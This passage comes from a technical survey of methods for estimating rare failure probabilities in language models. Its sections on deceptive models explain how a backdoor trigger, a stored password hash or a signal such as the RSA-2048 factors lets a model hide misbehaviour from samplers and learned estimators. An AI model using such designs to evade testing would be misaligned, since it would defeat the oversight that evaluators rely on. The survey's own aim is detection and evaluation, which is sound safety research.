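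$$65{,}536\times10^{-12}\approx6.6\times10^{-8}.$$

The chance that at least one of 10,000 labels includes it is about 0.07 percent. If none does, the labels scatter around $10^{-6}$, and an estimator trained on them learns half the true value.

Testing on held-out labels can't expose the mistake, because they come from the same sampler and also scatter around $10^{-6}$. The true standard deviation of a label is about 0.004, or 2,000 times the probability itself, but the usual error bars look fine because nearly all of that deviation comes from runs too rare to show up in practice.

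The labels are still unbiased. An input with the trigger has a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-12}=10^6$, so a run that drew one would give an estimate of about $10^6/65{,}536\approx15$. Multiplying this estimate by the tiny chance of such a run gives $10^{-6}$, which is the missing half.

A tester who saw a probability of 15 would probably discard it as a bug. Keeping it would not help training much either, because a single label of 15 among 10,000 raises the average label to about 0.0015, more than 700 times the true value. It is more sensible to inspect the input that caused it, because that input contains the trigger and the tester can build a second proposal around it.

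Whether an omission is noise or a blind spot depends on the size of the whole training set. If the proposal drew the trigger once in ten million draws, only about one label in 150 would include it, but 10,000 labels would contain about 66 hits. An estimator trained with a suitable loss could average over those hits if the cases share a pattern. At one hit in $10^{12}$ draws, the training set would need about 15 million labels to contain one hit on average.

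Random sampling would have found this trigger easily, since it occurs in one ordinary input in a million. The search for other failures made it a million times rarer. Hilton describes how, in general, a proposal that concentrates on a tiny subset of the failures produces enormous weights elsewhere. A proposal for importance sampling should cover every kind of input that causes a failure, whereas an attacker needs only one such input.

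One precaution is to draw a tenth of each label's inputs from the original distribution and compute the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, and 10,000 labels would include the trigger about 66 times, so the blind spot becomes ordinary noise. This doesn't work if the trigger is too rare. If the trigger had probability $10^{-8}$ and the findable inputs only $10^{-12}$, the labels' 66 million draws from the original distribution would have about an even chance of missing the trigger. If they missed it, the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

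### When an input is impossible to find but its probability is easy to estimate

It may be possible to work out the probability of a failure even if no sampler can find an example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but if the output behaves like a random string, the probability of each one is $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

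Importance sampling fails here because, like adversarial training, it needs examples of the behavior. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method (a systematic search for inputs that make a model misbehave) can also serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. Better red-teaming therefore shrinks the blind spots, but it can't remove those where the search is infeasible for everyone.

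A learned estimator could give the right answer for the hash even though no sampler could label that case. Suppose the target behavior is that the first $k$ bits are all zero. With a billion random inputs, a tester can measure the probability to within a few percent for $k$ up to 20, and the probability halves with each extra bit. An estimator that takes $k$ as input and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the probability would predict $2^{-256}$ for all 256 bits. That prediction also depends on the assumption that the line continues beyond the labeled cases, which the labels can't confirm.

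This reasoning assumes that the chosen output is not special. Suppose a model misbehaves when the hash of a password equals a value $v$ stored in its weights, and the input distribution is uniform over $2^{100}$ passwords. If $v$ is a random string, almost certainly no password matches, and the probability of misbehavior averaged over all possible values of $v$ is $2^{-256}$. If somebody produced $v$ by hashing one of the passwords, the true probability is at least $2^{-100}$, about $10^{47}$ times as high. The two models differ only in $v$, and nobody can feasibly tell from $v$ how it was produced. Any estimate therefore depends on a judgment about how likely it is that somebody planted the password.

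### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues studied a similar question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where one model, the student, learns from labels supplied by another, the teacher. They trained large language models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones. There was a gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels, and they measured how much of it the student closed.

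The students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half the gap, but when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of it. A modified loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers helped considerably on the language tasks. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

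In these experiments, the new information came from the student's pretraining. The large models had already learned a lot about ethics, sentiment and common sense from text, so imperfect labels were enough to show them which task to do. Pretraining on text may teach an estimator of rare failures what harmful requests look like, but not which obscure input makes a particular network fail.

#### Errors that the student can copy

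Burns and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that is closer to the hidden-trigger example. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions, with a teacher that used only some of the features and a student that used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it did not improve much on the teacher. When they instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

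They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy without the flips, so it had removed the noise but kept the systematic mistakes. An estimator trained on importance sampling labels that are both noisy and too low would likewise remove the noise and keep the underestimate.

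Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student, one that finds the best fit to its labels within a fixed set of linear functions. Let $f$ be the truth and $e$ the teacher's error, so that the labels are $f+e$. Write $P$ for the part of a function that the student can represent and $Q$ for the rest. The average squared errors are

$$\text{teacher: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad\text{student: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qf\|^2.$$

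The student drops the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent, $Qe$, but also loses the part of the truth that it can't represent, $Qf$. It is more accurate than the teacher only if $Qe$ is larger than $Qf$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the largest error.

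In the hidden-trigger example, every label is about half the true value. An estimator that can represent the true probabilities can represent half of them just as easily, so it copies the whole error, and making it more flexible doesn't help.

An estimator can be more accurate than a bad label when the sampler misses the trigger only occasionally. Suppose the sampler finds the trigger in nine out of ten models that the estimator cannot distinguish. Nine labels are then $2\times10^{-6}$ and one is $10^{-6}$, and the estimator predicts their mean, $1.9\times10^{-6}$, for all ten. The successful searches on similar models nearly correct the bad label. If the sampler fails on nine of the ten, the estimator predicts $1.1\times10^{-6}$ for all ten, which is less accurate than the one good label.

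#### More labels, more samplers and longer training

Using several samplers helps only if they miss different things. Li and Cai show that agreement among teachers is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because the labels would be the same if the truth were higher by some amount and every teacher's error were lower by that amount. They construct two situations with identical labels in which training on a given teacher's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Without some correct labels, any test of whether this training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

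A small number of correct labels can settle such questions. When the labels are used to choose how much weight to give each teacher, the number needed depends on how many differences between the teachers remain unresolved, rather than on the size of the student. But weights that add up to one can't remove an error that all the teachers share. If every sampler omits the same trigger, the estimator itself has to be trained on correct labels that include cases with that trigger.

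More training on the sampler's labels doesn't remove a shared error either. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit its teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly. In their experiments, where the gaps between teacher and student were largest, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of small image networks. With plentiful data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but longer training could undo the improvement.

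It is hard to know when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when true accuracy peaked closed about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping according to the teacher's labels. Held-out sampler labels help detect memorized noise, but using them to choose the stopping point would favor an estimator that reproduces the sampler's omissions.

Theory published in 2026 also separates noise from systematic error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linear students that learn from weaker teachers and finds that the student can filter out noise left over from the teacher's training and recover the best solution for the teacher's own features. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews earlier theory and concludes that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction, and that confidently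 wrong labels do more damage when the new cases differ from the old ones.

The mix of cases can matter even with unlimited labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a student trained on a teacher's labels, where the share of unusual examples, such as a cow photographed in a desert, can differ between the teacher's training data and the student's. In their linear model, the student always beats the teacher with enough labels if the two shares are equal. If the shares differ, the student may never beat the teacher, and any advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. A sampler tuned on ordinary models and then used to label many unusual ones could create the same problem.

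Their remedy, retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, improved results across ten pairs of teacher and student. It would probably not help with the hidden trigger. All the labels there are $10^{-6}$, so the estimator would be most confident where the sampler had made the same omission every time.

#### Changing what the student learns from

Some training methods make it harder for an error to spread from teacher to student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, so the student gets little feedback on mistakes it never makes. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with Qwen3, an open language model, and a teacher that made a particular error. When the student already made the error in at least 0.11 percent of its samples, 42 training steps raised its error rate to at least half the teacher's. When the student started at 0.05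 percent or below, the error did not spread.

However, a rare error could spread along with a common correction. In one experiment, the teacher taught the student to stop running past the end of a list, but the student also learned to end lists too early, which it had never done before. An estimator trained on a fixed set of sampler labels lacks even the partial protection of choosing its own answers, so every label that omits the trigger pushes it directly toward the wrong number.

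*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead gives the model a description of the evaluator during training, then asks it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The paper argues that training can favor systematic errors because a simple bad habit may satisfy a flawed evaluator in many cases. A developer could adapt the idea by telling the estimator how many draws went into each label, then asking for the answer with unlimited draws. If taking more draws regularly uncovers more failures, the estimator could learn how much to raise its predictions. In the hidden-trigger example, labels based on ten times as many draws would still be about $10^{-6}$, so the estimator would learn not to raise its predictions.

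### Networks built to have known probabilities

Networks with planted triggers can supply correct training labels as well as test cases, because the failure probability can be calculated from how the network was built, without a sampler having to find the failure. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives a minimal example. The network takes one number from a standard normal distribution, subtracts 10, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is nonzero with probability about $8\times10^{-24}$. This probability can be calculated directly from the normal distribution, although no feasible number of random inputs would distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero.

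Changing the 10 to a 6 raises the probability to about $10^{-9}$, so a developer can make labels at any level of rarity with almost no compute. For language models, the developer could train the model to fail on a secret phrase and calculate how often the input distribution produces that phrase. The altered model's label would be the calculated probability of the planted failure plus a sampled estimate of the probability of existing failures. This would give the estimator examples in which the sampler's estimate is $10^{-6}$ and the correct answer is $2\times10^{-6}$.

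The estimator also needs an input that the trigger affects, such as the model's weights, because the model's responses to ordinary prompts may not change. The developer can train the estimator on triggers planted by one method and test it on triggers planted by another, to check that it has not merely learned to recognize how the developer plants them. Both kinds of trigger are still artificial, so passing this test does not show that the estimator works on triggers the developer did not plant.

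The share of planted networks in the training set also affects the estimates. Suppose the estimator can't tell from its input whether a model has a trigger. If half the training models have one that fires with probability $10^{-6}$, the estimator learns to add $5\times10^{-7}$ to every estimate. If only one real model in a thousand has such a trigger, the correct average addition is $10^{-9}$. A developer who chooses the training mix therefore supplies a guess about how common hidden triggers are, and where the weights give no clue, that guess determines how much the estimator adds.

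The password example is an extreme case. Even with exact labels for both kinds of model, an estimator would not learn to distinguish a stored hash of a real password from a random string. It could learn to detect that a model compares a hash with a stored value, which would be a useful warning, but the probability it reported would depend on how often the training examples contained a real password.

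### Consistency between answers

Burns and colleagues suggest consistency as a property that developers can check without knowing the right answers. Probabilities obey several rules that a learned estimator might break. For example, if two behaviors can't occur together, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. If an input distribution is an equal mixture of two others, a behavior's probability on the mixture is the average of its probabilities on those two distributions.

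These rules can carry information from a well-measured case to a poorly measured one. Suppose one ordinary input in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model misbehaves on every input that contains it. A sampler that draws from the whole distribution may miss this, but a few draws from inputs with the phrase would show a failure rate near 100 percent. The mixture rule then requires an estimate of at least $10^{-6}$ for the whole distribution. The new information comes from the restricted sample, which someone had to think to request.

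Checking an estimator's answers for consistency can't by itself expose a blind spot. An estimator could always give the exact probability that the model misbehaves on an input without the trigger. Its answers would obey every rule of probability, because they would be the true probabilities of a slightly different event. Somebody would discover the error only by obtaining a label on inputs where the trigger is common.

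A more demanding rule is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A rain forecaster who knows their forecasts are usually too low should already have raised them. An estimator can use past corrections to follow this rule. Suppose a tester reruns 100 old cases with a thousand times the original budget, and the estimate stays the same in 80 cases and rises tenfold in 20. On average the new estimate is $0.8\times1+0.2\times10=2.8$ times the old one, so an estimator with no way to tell which cases will rise should multiply its estimates by 2.8.

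This correction allows for blind spots in general without locating any particular one, but it includes only those that can be found with the larger budget. In the hidden-trigger example, a rerun with a thousand times as many draws would still have less than a one in 10,000 chance of including the trigger. The past cases also have to resemble the new ones, so corrections recorded for ordinary models provide little evidence about a model designed to escape testing.

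The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has explored the same rule as a requirement for mechanistic estimators, but it is difficult to make precise. One version requires an estimator's prediction of its own later estimate to equal its current estimate, but a program could satisfy this by detecting the question and returning its current estimate. In March 2025, Wu wrote that there was still no satisfactory list of properties for a general mechanistic estimator. For a learned estimator, a more practical use of the rule is to compare old estimates with better ones, though each comparison requires a new label that takes a lot of work to produce.

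### Behavior that a model hides on purpose

Suppose a deceptive model waits for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. The model can recognize the factors without storing them, by multiplying a proposed pair. A random number of the right length is one of the factors with probability roughly $10^{-308}$. If the model has any other way of failing with probability $10^{-20}$, the signal adds only about one part in $10^{288}$ to the total probability of failure, so training the model to lower its total estimated risk would almost certainly leave its response to the signal intact.

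Wu and Hilton offer a partial answer in their discussion of deceptive models, where they suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident. If that worked perfectly, accidental failures would not obscure the signal, and even a tiny probability would be suspicious. But the estimator would then have to distinguish $10^{-308}$ from zero, and sampler labels would be zero in both cases.

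Another possibility is to change the question so that the signal is no longer rare. Hilton suggests in his talk that an input distribution could be defined by a condition, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. The tester may be unable to produce an example, but an estimator that reasons about the model's structure might still be able to use the definition. For RSA-2048, the condition would be that the input contains the correct factors, and the model fails on every such input.

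This would help only a tester who had thought of the right condition. It would not help importance sampling, which still needs inputs to run. A learned estimator could take a written condition as part of its input, but it would need correct labels for similar conditions, which would have to come from networks built for the purpose.

With less exotic signals, the problem is that the tester has to invent a distribution containing convincing examples of a situation nobody can fully describe. Randomizing the details, as in the 2032 example, may not be enough. Hilton acknowledged that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since testers must also imagine plausible situations for it. A distribution is still easier to provide than a single input that works.

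Estimates on real inputs also depend on facts about the world. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each appears in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of failure is $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always appear together, it is $2\times10^{-4}$, 25 million times as high. The model's weights may contain no information about which case holds, but an estimator trained on labels from real prompts can learn which properties tend to occur together, except in combinations that never appear in its data.

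ARC's response to such problems is that an estimator may not need absolute accuracy, only as much information as the model has. A model that responds to a signal must contain a mechanism that detects it, and that mechanism could be visible even if the signal is not. Hilton describes a model in which three neurons each detect a different detail, such as the president's name, and together trigger the bad behavior. An estimator could detect this arrangement and report a risk without identifying what would activate any of the neurons.

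It is unclear what this standard requires in practice. If a model explicitly estimates the chance of seeing its signal, reading that estimate is a case of the general problem of extracting a model's beliefs, which methods for estimating probabilities over many inputs don't directly address. If the relevant knowledge is only implicit in the weights, nobody has defined precisely what it means for an estimator to match it. There may also be too many routes to a bad outcome to track. A chatbot given ten random words could arrive at a threat at the end of a long reply in countless ways, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

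Evidence from 2026 weakens the last objection for ordinary failures. Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare outputs without having to list every route to them, but their retrained copies could learn from successful examples. When a model deliberately hides a behavior behind a signal that nobody can produce, the tester may have no such examples. An estimator trained on the resulting zeros would predict that the model is safe.

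## Learning to guide or correct the sampler instead of replacing it

Much of the sampler's work repeats from case to case, especially the search for inputs that cause the failure. A network can learn that part while fresh samples still determine the final number. It can suggest inputs for the sampler to try, or it can predict outcomes, which the sampler then corrects. Both designs take more compute per answer than a learned estimator, but the network's mistakes don't go directly into the reported probability.

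### Learning where to sample

Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019), in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, trained networks that take a description of a problem and output a proposal distribution for it. Their general method learns three proposals per problem, but estimating a failure probability requires only one, because the quantity being averaged is never negative and the tester usually knows the input distribution exactly.

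Let $\theta$ describe the case, and let $C_\theta(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ causes the failure and 0 otherwise. The ideal proposal is $g_\theta(x)=p(x)\,C_\theta(x)/\mu_\theta$. A natural objective is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $g_\theta$ and the network's proposal $q$, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. But that objective contains the unknown probability $\mu_\theta$. Goliński and colleagues weight each case in proportion to $\mu_\theta$, which cancels it and leaves

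$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\;x\sim p}\big[-C_\theta(x)\,\log q(x\mid\theta)\big].$$

Training draws a case and an input, checks whether the input causes the failure, and if so makes that input more likely under the proposal for that case. Each case is therefore weighted by its failure probability, so a case at $10^{-5}$ counts 10,000 times as much as one at $10^{-9}$. This would not matter for a perfect network, which could match the ideal proposal in every case, but a real network has to compromise between cases. The method allows other weights, so a developer could divide each case's loss by a rough estimate of its failure probability.

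The scarcity of failures is a bigger obstacle. At $\mu=10^{-9}$, only one input in a billion contributes anything to the loss. Goliński and colleagues tested the method on the chance that a normally distributed variable exceeds a threshold. They drew their training inputs from beyond the threshold, which was possible because they knew where the tail was. For a language model, the training inputs would have to come from importance sampling, so a learned proposal depends on the label generator just as a learned estimator does. However, a run with 1,000 hits supplies 1,000 training examples for the proposal and only one label for the estimator.

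In the one-dimensional test, the method needed about a thousandth as many samples as the best possible self-normalized sampler (one that, like MHIS, estimates an unknown constant from the same samples). In a simulation of cancer treatment, two samples from each learned proposal gave an estimate as accurate as about 10,000 samples from a learned proposal that ignored the quantity of interest. In five dimensions, the learned proposals fitted less well, and the method no longer beat the best possible self-normalized sampler. The space of 30-token inputs is much larger than the spaces in these tests.

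### Learning how to search

A network of this kind needs a full description of the case before it starts. *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) removes that requirement. Adaptive importance sampling draws a batch, uses the results to improve the proposal and repeats, as ITGIS does with its token scores. The paper replaces the hand-designed rule for improving the proposal with a small network. The proposal is a mixture of bell curves, and after each batch the network moves and resizes them using the samples, their weights and the gradients of the target density.

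For each training target $p$, the objective averages the mismatch over all $T$ updates:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T+1}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p).$$

Training needs no probability labels, because the target's unknown normalizing constant adds the same amount to the objective whatever the proposal is. The targets come from four families: funnel-shaped distributions, banana-shaped distributions, posteriors of a linear regression model, and posteriors of a hierarchical model.

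Carter and colleagues compared the learned rule with three fixed rules at the same number of density evaluations, counting each gradient as two evaluations. The most relevant score is the error in the log normalizing constant, because a failure probability is the normalizing constant of $p(x)\,C(M(x))$.

| Target family | Learned rule | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel, 5 dimensions | 0.13 | 0.18 |
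| Funnel, 25 dimensions | 0.27 | 4.28 |
| Funnel, 50 dimensions | 0.29 | 18.60 |
| Hierarchical model, 5 dimensions | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Hierarchical model, 25 dimensions | 1.28 | 19.31 |

An error of 0.29 means being off by a factor of 1.3, and an error of 18.6 means a factor of more than 100 million. The learned rule did much worse on some problems even within its training family. Its average error for linear regression in 25 dimensions was 374, which would make it useless for estimating a probability.

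Training used 1,500 batches of 32 targets, or 48,000 runs of the sampler. It took only 3 to 15 minutes because these densities are quick to evaluate. If each run took 65,536 passes through a language model, training would need about three billion passes, four times as many as in the earlier worked example with full-compute labels.

To test the rule outside its training family, Carter and colleagues changed the range of one parameter at a time, for instance by making the bananas more curved. The learned rule produced the closest proposal in 12 of the 20 tests. A fixed rule produced a closer one on strongly curved bananas in 25 dimensions, and the learned rule's results diverged on the larger shift of the hierarchical model. These failures are a reason to keep a fixed rule as a fallback when using a learned one.

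The objective also does little to prevent blind spots. In the hidden-trigger example, a proposal that covers the findable failures perfectly but almost never draws the trigger has a KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ of only 0.69. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which Goliński and colleagues use, is about 13. But training with that direction works well only with samples from the target itself, which a sampler with a blind spot can't supply. Carter and colleagues found that true samples reduced the error on 25-dimensional bananas from 2.1 to 1.1, while reweighted samples from the sampler's own proposals raised it to 6.7.

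### Guiding a language model one token at a time

Text is made of discrete tokens, so moving bell curves around doesn't apply directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide the sampler while the model is writing. They train a twist function $\psi$, a network that scores each partly written answer. The ideal score is proportional to the probability that the answer will end in the target behavior, so a twist function is itself a learned estimator of rare-event probabilities, used inside a sampler. The sampler keeps many partial answers and repeats these steps:

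1. Add one token to each partial answer, drawn from a proposal $q$.
2. Give each partial answer the weight
$$w_t=\frac{p(s_t\mid s_{1:t-1})}{q(s_t\mid s_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})},$$
where $s_{1:t}$ is the answer so far and $p$ is the original model.
3. Copy answers with high weights and drop answers with low ones.

At the last token, the actual check for the target behavior replaces $\psi_t$. The estimate is the product of the average weights at each step. Each twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the twists cancel. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the twists are, provided they never rule out an answer that could show the behavior.

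Bad twists add noise, and good ones are hard to learn because training needs examples of the rare event, as Yang and colleagues noted. Zhao and colleagues take these examples from ordinary runs when the event is common enough, and otherwise from the guided sampler itself. Generation also takes more compute, because drawing tokens from a proposal built on the twists requires two forward passes, one for the original model and one for the twist, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out.

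Liu and colleagues compared twisted sampling, the tuned proposal of Angell and colleagues, and a method of their own that requires no training. The target behavior was a toxic continuation of a children's story by a 33-million-parameter model, with a probability of about $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Each method had 40 runs of 14,336 samples. The last row of the table gives the calculated result for random sampling with the same number of samples.

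| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sampling | $1.37\times10^{-5}$ | $4.31\times10^{-5}$ | 12.5% |
| Tuned proposal | $1.67\times10^{-5}$ | $3.72\times10^{-5}$ | 10.9% |
| Untrained method, least variable setting | $1.29\times10^{-5}$ | $2.00\times10^{-5}$ | 2.9% |
| Random sampling | $1.24\times10^{-5}$ | $2.94\times10^{-5}$ | 84% |

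The trained methods return zero far less often than random sampling would, but their estimates vary more. Occasional very large estimates would explain the extra variation. Yang and colleagues describe such estimates occurring when a proposal gives too little probability to some of the event's outputs. The average estimates don't show which method is better, because the average for twisted sampling is uncertain by about half its value.

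The results on harmful requests were worse. With 1,024 answers per run from Llama-3.1-8B, twisted sampling gave an estimate of zero in all five runs for a request about illegal goods. The model complies with that request 0.25 percent of the time, so random sampling would find two or three harmful answers per run, and a learned guide can clearly be worse than no guide. The tuned proposal gave an estimate of 0.57 percent. Better tuning might change these results, since Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and Angell and colleagues reported 10- to 20-fold savings in their own tests.

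A proposal trained for one behavior is also hard to reuse for another. An ideal proposal for a narrow definition of toxicity, for example, never draws the outputs that only a broader definition includes. In a second story experiment, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling and re-estimated the probability from the same samples. For the broadest definition, estimates from the two trained methods were about 60 percent off, while those from the versions of the untrained method were 1 to 14 percent off.

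Angell and colleagues guard against such gaps by mixing the original model's next-token probabilities into the proposal. If half the mixture comes from the original model, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the limit over 20 tokens is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Their method can also switch back to the original model partway through, which lowers the limit to $2^5 = 32$ if only the first five tokens come from the mixture.

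### Predictions that cancel sampling noise

A network can also help after the sampling is done. Suppose $X$ is a sampled estimate and $Y$ is a quantity measured on the same samples whose true average $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is known. If $Y$ came out above its average and the two are positively correlated, $X$ is probably too high as well, so the tester reports

$$X-\beta\,(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y]).$$

Here $Y$ is a control variate. The correction is zero on average, so for any fixed $\beta$ it leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

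$$\mathrm{Var}(X)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

which is smallest at $\beta=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$ for a correlation of $\rho$. With $\rho=0.9$, 19 percent of the variance remains, so the tester needs about a fifth of the samples. With $\rho=0.5$, the tester still needs three quarters of them.

For rare failures, $Y$ could be the output of a network that takes little compute to run and flags inputs likely to make the model fail. The tester can estimate the average of $Y$ by running this network on far more inputs than the model. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) explains that the network doesn't have to be accurate, because any systematic error appears in both $Y$ and its average, and so cancels.

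But a high correlation is hard to reach. For a rare failure and a yes-or-no flag, $\rho^2$ is approximately the share of failures that the network flags times the share of flagged inputs that fail. If both are 90 percent, $\rho$ is 0.9. If the network flags 90 percent of failures but only 10 percent of flagged inputs fail, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the saving is 9 percent. The same network would be much more useful for guiding the sampler, because one in ten of the inputs it flags is a failure.

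Even with a correlation of 0.9, random sampling is impractical, because measuring $10^{-9}$ to within ten percent would take 19 billion runs instead of 100 billion. The correction therefore has to be combined with importance sampling, and the average of $Y$ has to be known to a precision finer than $10^{-9}$. Estimating that average is also a rare-event problem, unless $Y$ is simple enough for its average to be calculated. For the zebra network, a flag for three zebras has an average of exactly $10^{-9}$ and cancels all the noise from zebra inputs. But the proposal still almost never draws "quagga", so nearly every run would give exactly $10^{-9}$, with no visible error, when the true value is four times as high.

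### Correcting many predictions with a few fresh labels

Sometimes the developer wants an average over many cases, such as the expected rate of harmful answers across 100,000 prompts. In prediction-powered inference, a learned estimator makes a prediction for each prompt, and fresh labels on a random few are used to correct the average. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), the idea arose independently in survey sampling in the 1970s, in research on missing data in 1994 and in machine learning in 2023. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an example from AI evaluation, where an automated rater scores many answers and human experts score a small sample.

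*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labeled}}\big(Z_j-\lambda g_j\big),$$

where $g_j$ is the prediction for case $j$, $Z_j$ is its fresh label, $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of unlabeled and labeled cases, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the predictions average $2.0\times10^{-6}$ over the unlabeled prompts. On 500 labeled prompts the predictions average $2.1\times10^{-6}$ and the labels $3.1\times10^{-6}$. The corrected average is $3.0\times10^{-6}$. The result is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ if the labels are unbiased, even if the predictions are not.

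*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) shows that such an estimate is a control variate, so the savings follow the same formula. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that if predictions explain half the variation in the labels, only half as many labels are needed.

That is hard with importance sampling labels, because much of their variation is noise that no prediction can explain. If unbiased labels are typically off by a factor of five, even a perfect prediction of the true probabilities explains at most about 8 percent of the variation. The correction removes the uncertainty caused by labeling only some prompts, but not the noise in each label, so it helps mainly when the labels are precise.

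Random checks can also fail when a few prompts account for most of the risk. If one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate of one percent and the rest have almost none, the average is about $10^{-6}$, but 500 random checks have only a 5 percent chance of including a risky prompt. An estimator that misses those prompts would usually pass. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that with few labels, only very accurate predictions help, and random predictions can make the estimate worse.

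### Comparing the three designs

The table extends the earlier worked example, in which a direct answer takes 65,536 passes, while labels and training together take 755 million. It assumes that all three networks take the same compute to train, that a learned proposal cuts the samples needed by a factor of ten, and that a learned correction has a correlation of 0.9.

| | Learned answer | Learned proposal | Learned correction |
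|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per answer | 100 | about 6,550 | about 12,450 |
| Break-even count | 11,500 | 12,800 | 14,200 |
| Effect of a bad network | A wrong answer with no warning | More noise, and possibly missed failures | Little, if $\beta$ is close to zero |
| Gradient for lowering the model's risk | Yes, if the network reads the model's weights or activations | Only from failures the sampler finds | From the network, corrected by failures the sampler finds |

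Keeping the fresh samples barely changes the break-even count, because avoiding 80 or 90 percent of the work saves nearly as much as avoiding all of it until the number of answers gets large. For 100,000 answers, the learned answer takes about 0.8 billion passes in total, the proposal 1.4 billion and the correction 2.0 billion, compared with 6.6 billion for direct computation. An auditor who has enough compute to train any of these networks usually has enough to draw the fresh samples too.

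The difference is much larger when every training step includes the estimate. A step that takes 3,000 passes would take more than three times as long with a learned proposal, but only about 3 percent longer with a learned answer, or about 10 percent longer if a backward pass is added to compute a gradient. However, nothing checks that gradient. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates* uses exact gradients from a small batch to correct quickly computed approximate gradients from a large batch. For rare failures, the exact gradients would have to come from hits.

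A learned correction is safer than a learned proposal, the other design that keeps the sampler. If the correction's predictions are useless, the tester can set $\beta$ to zero and recover the original estimate. A bad proposal, however, has already drawn samples from the wrong places by the time the tester discovers the problem. Drawing some inputs from the original distribution limits that damage. A developer can also use a learned proposal and a learned correction together.

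### Errors that fresh samples don't reach

Fresh samples can correct the network's errors only on inputs that the sampler reaches. In the hidden-trigger example, the labels and the estimator's predictions are both about $10^{-6}$, half the true value. If the developer checks 500 cases with the same proposal, the 33 million draws have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger, and the correction comes out close to zero. The same number of draws from the original input distribution would include it about 33 times. The checks should therefore use a different sampler from the one that produced the labels.

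Zhao and colleagues offer a related test. Ordinary runs of their sampler give, on average, a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability, and runs built around a real example of the event give an upper bound. A wide gap between the two indicates that the sampler is missing something. The examples have to come from the original model, in their natural proportions. If they all came from the sampler's own search, the two bounds could agree on the wrong value. In the hidden-trigger case, about five million ordinary runs of the model would supply ten failures, and the chance that none of them contains the trigger is one in 1,024.

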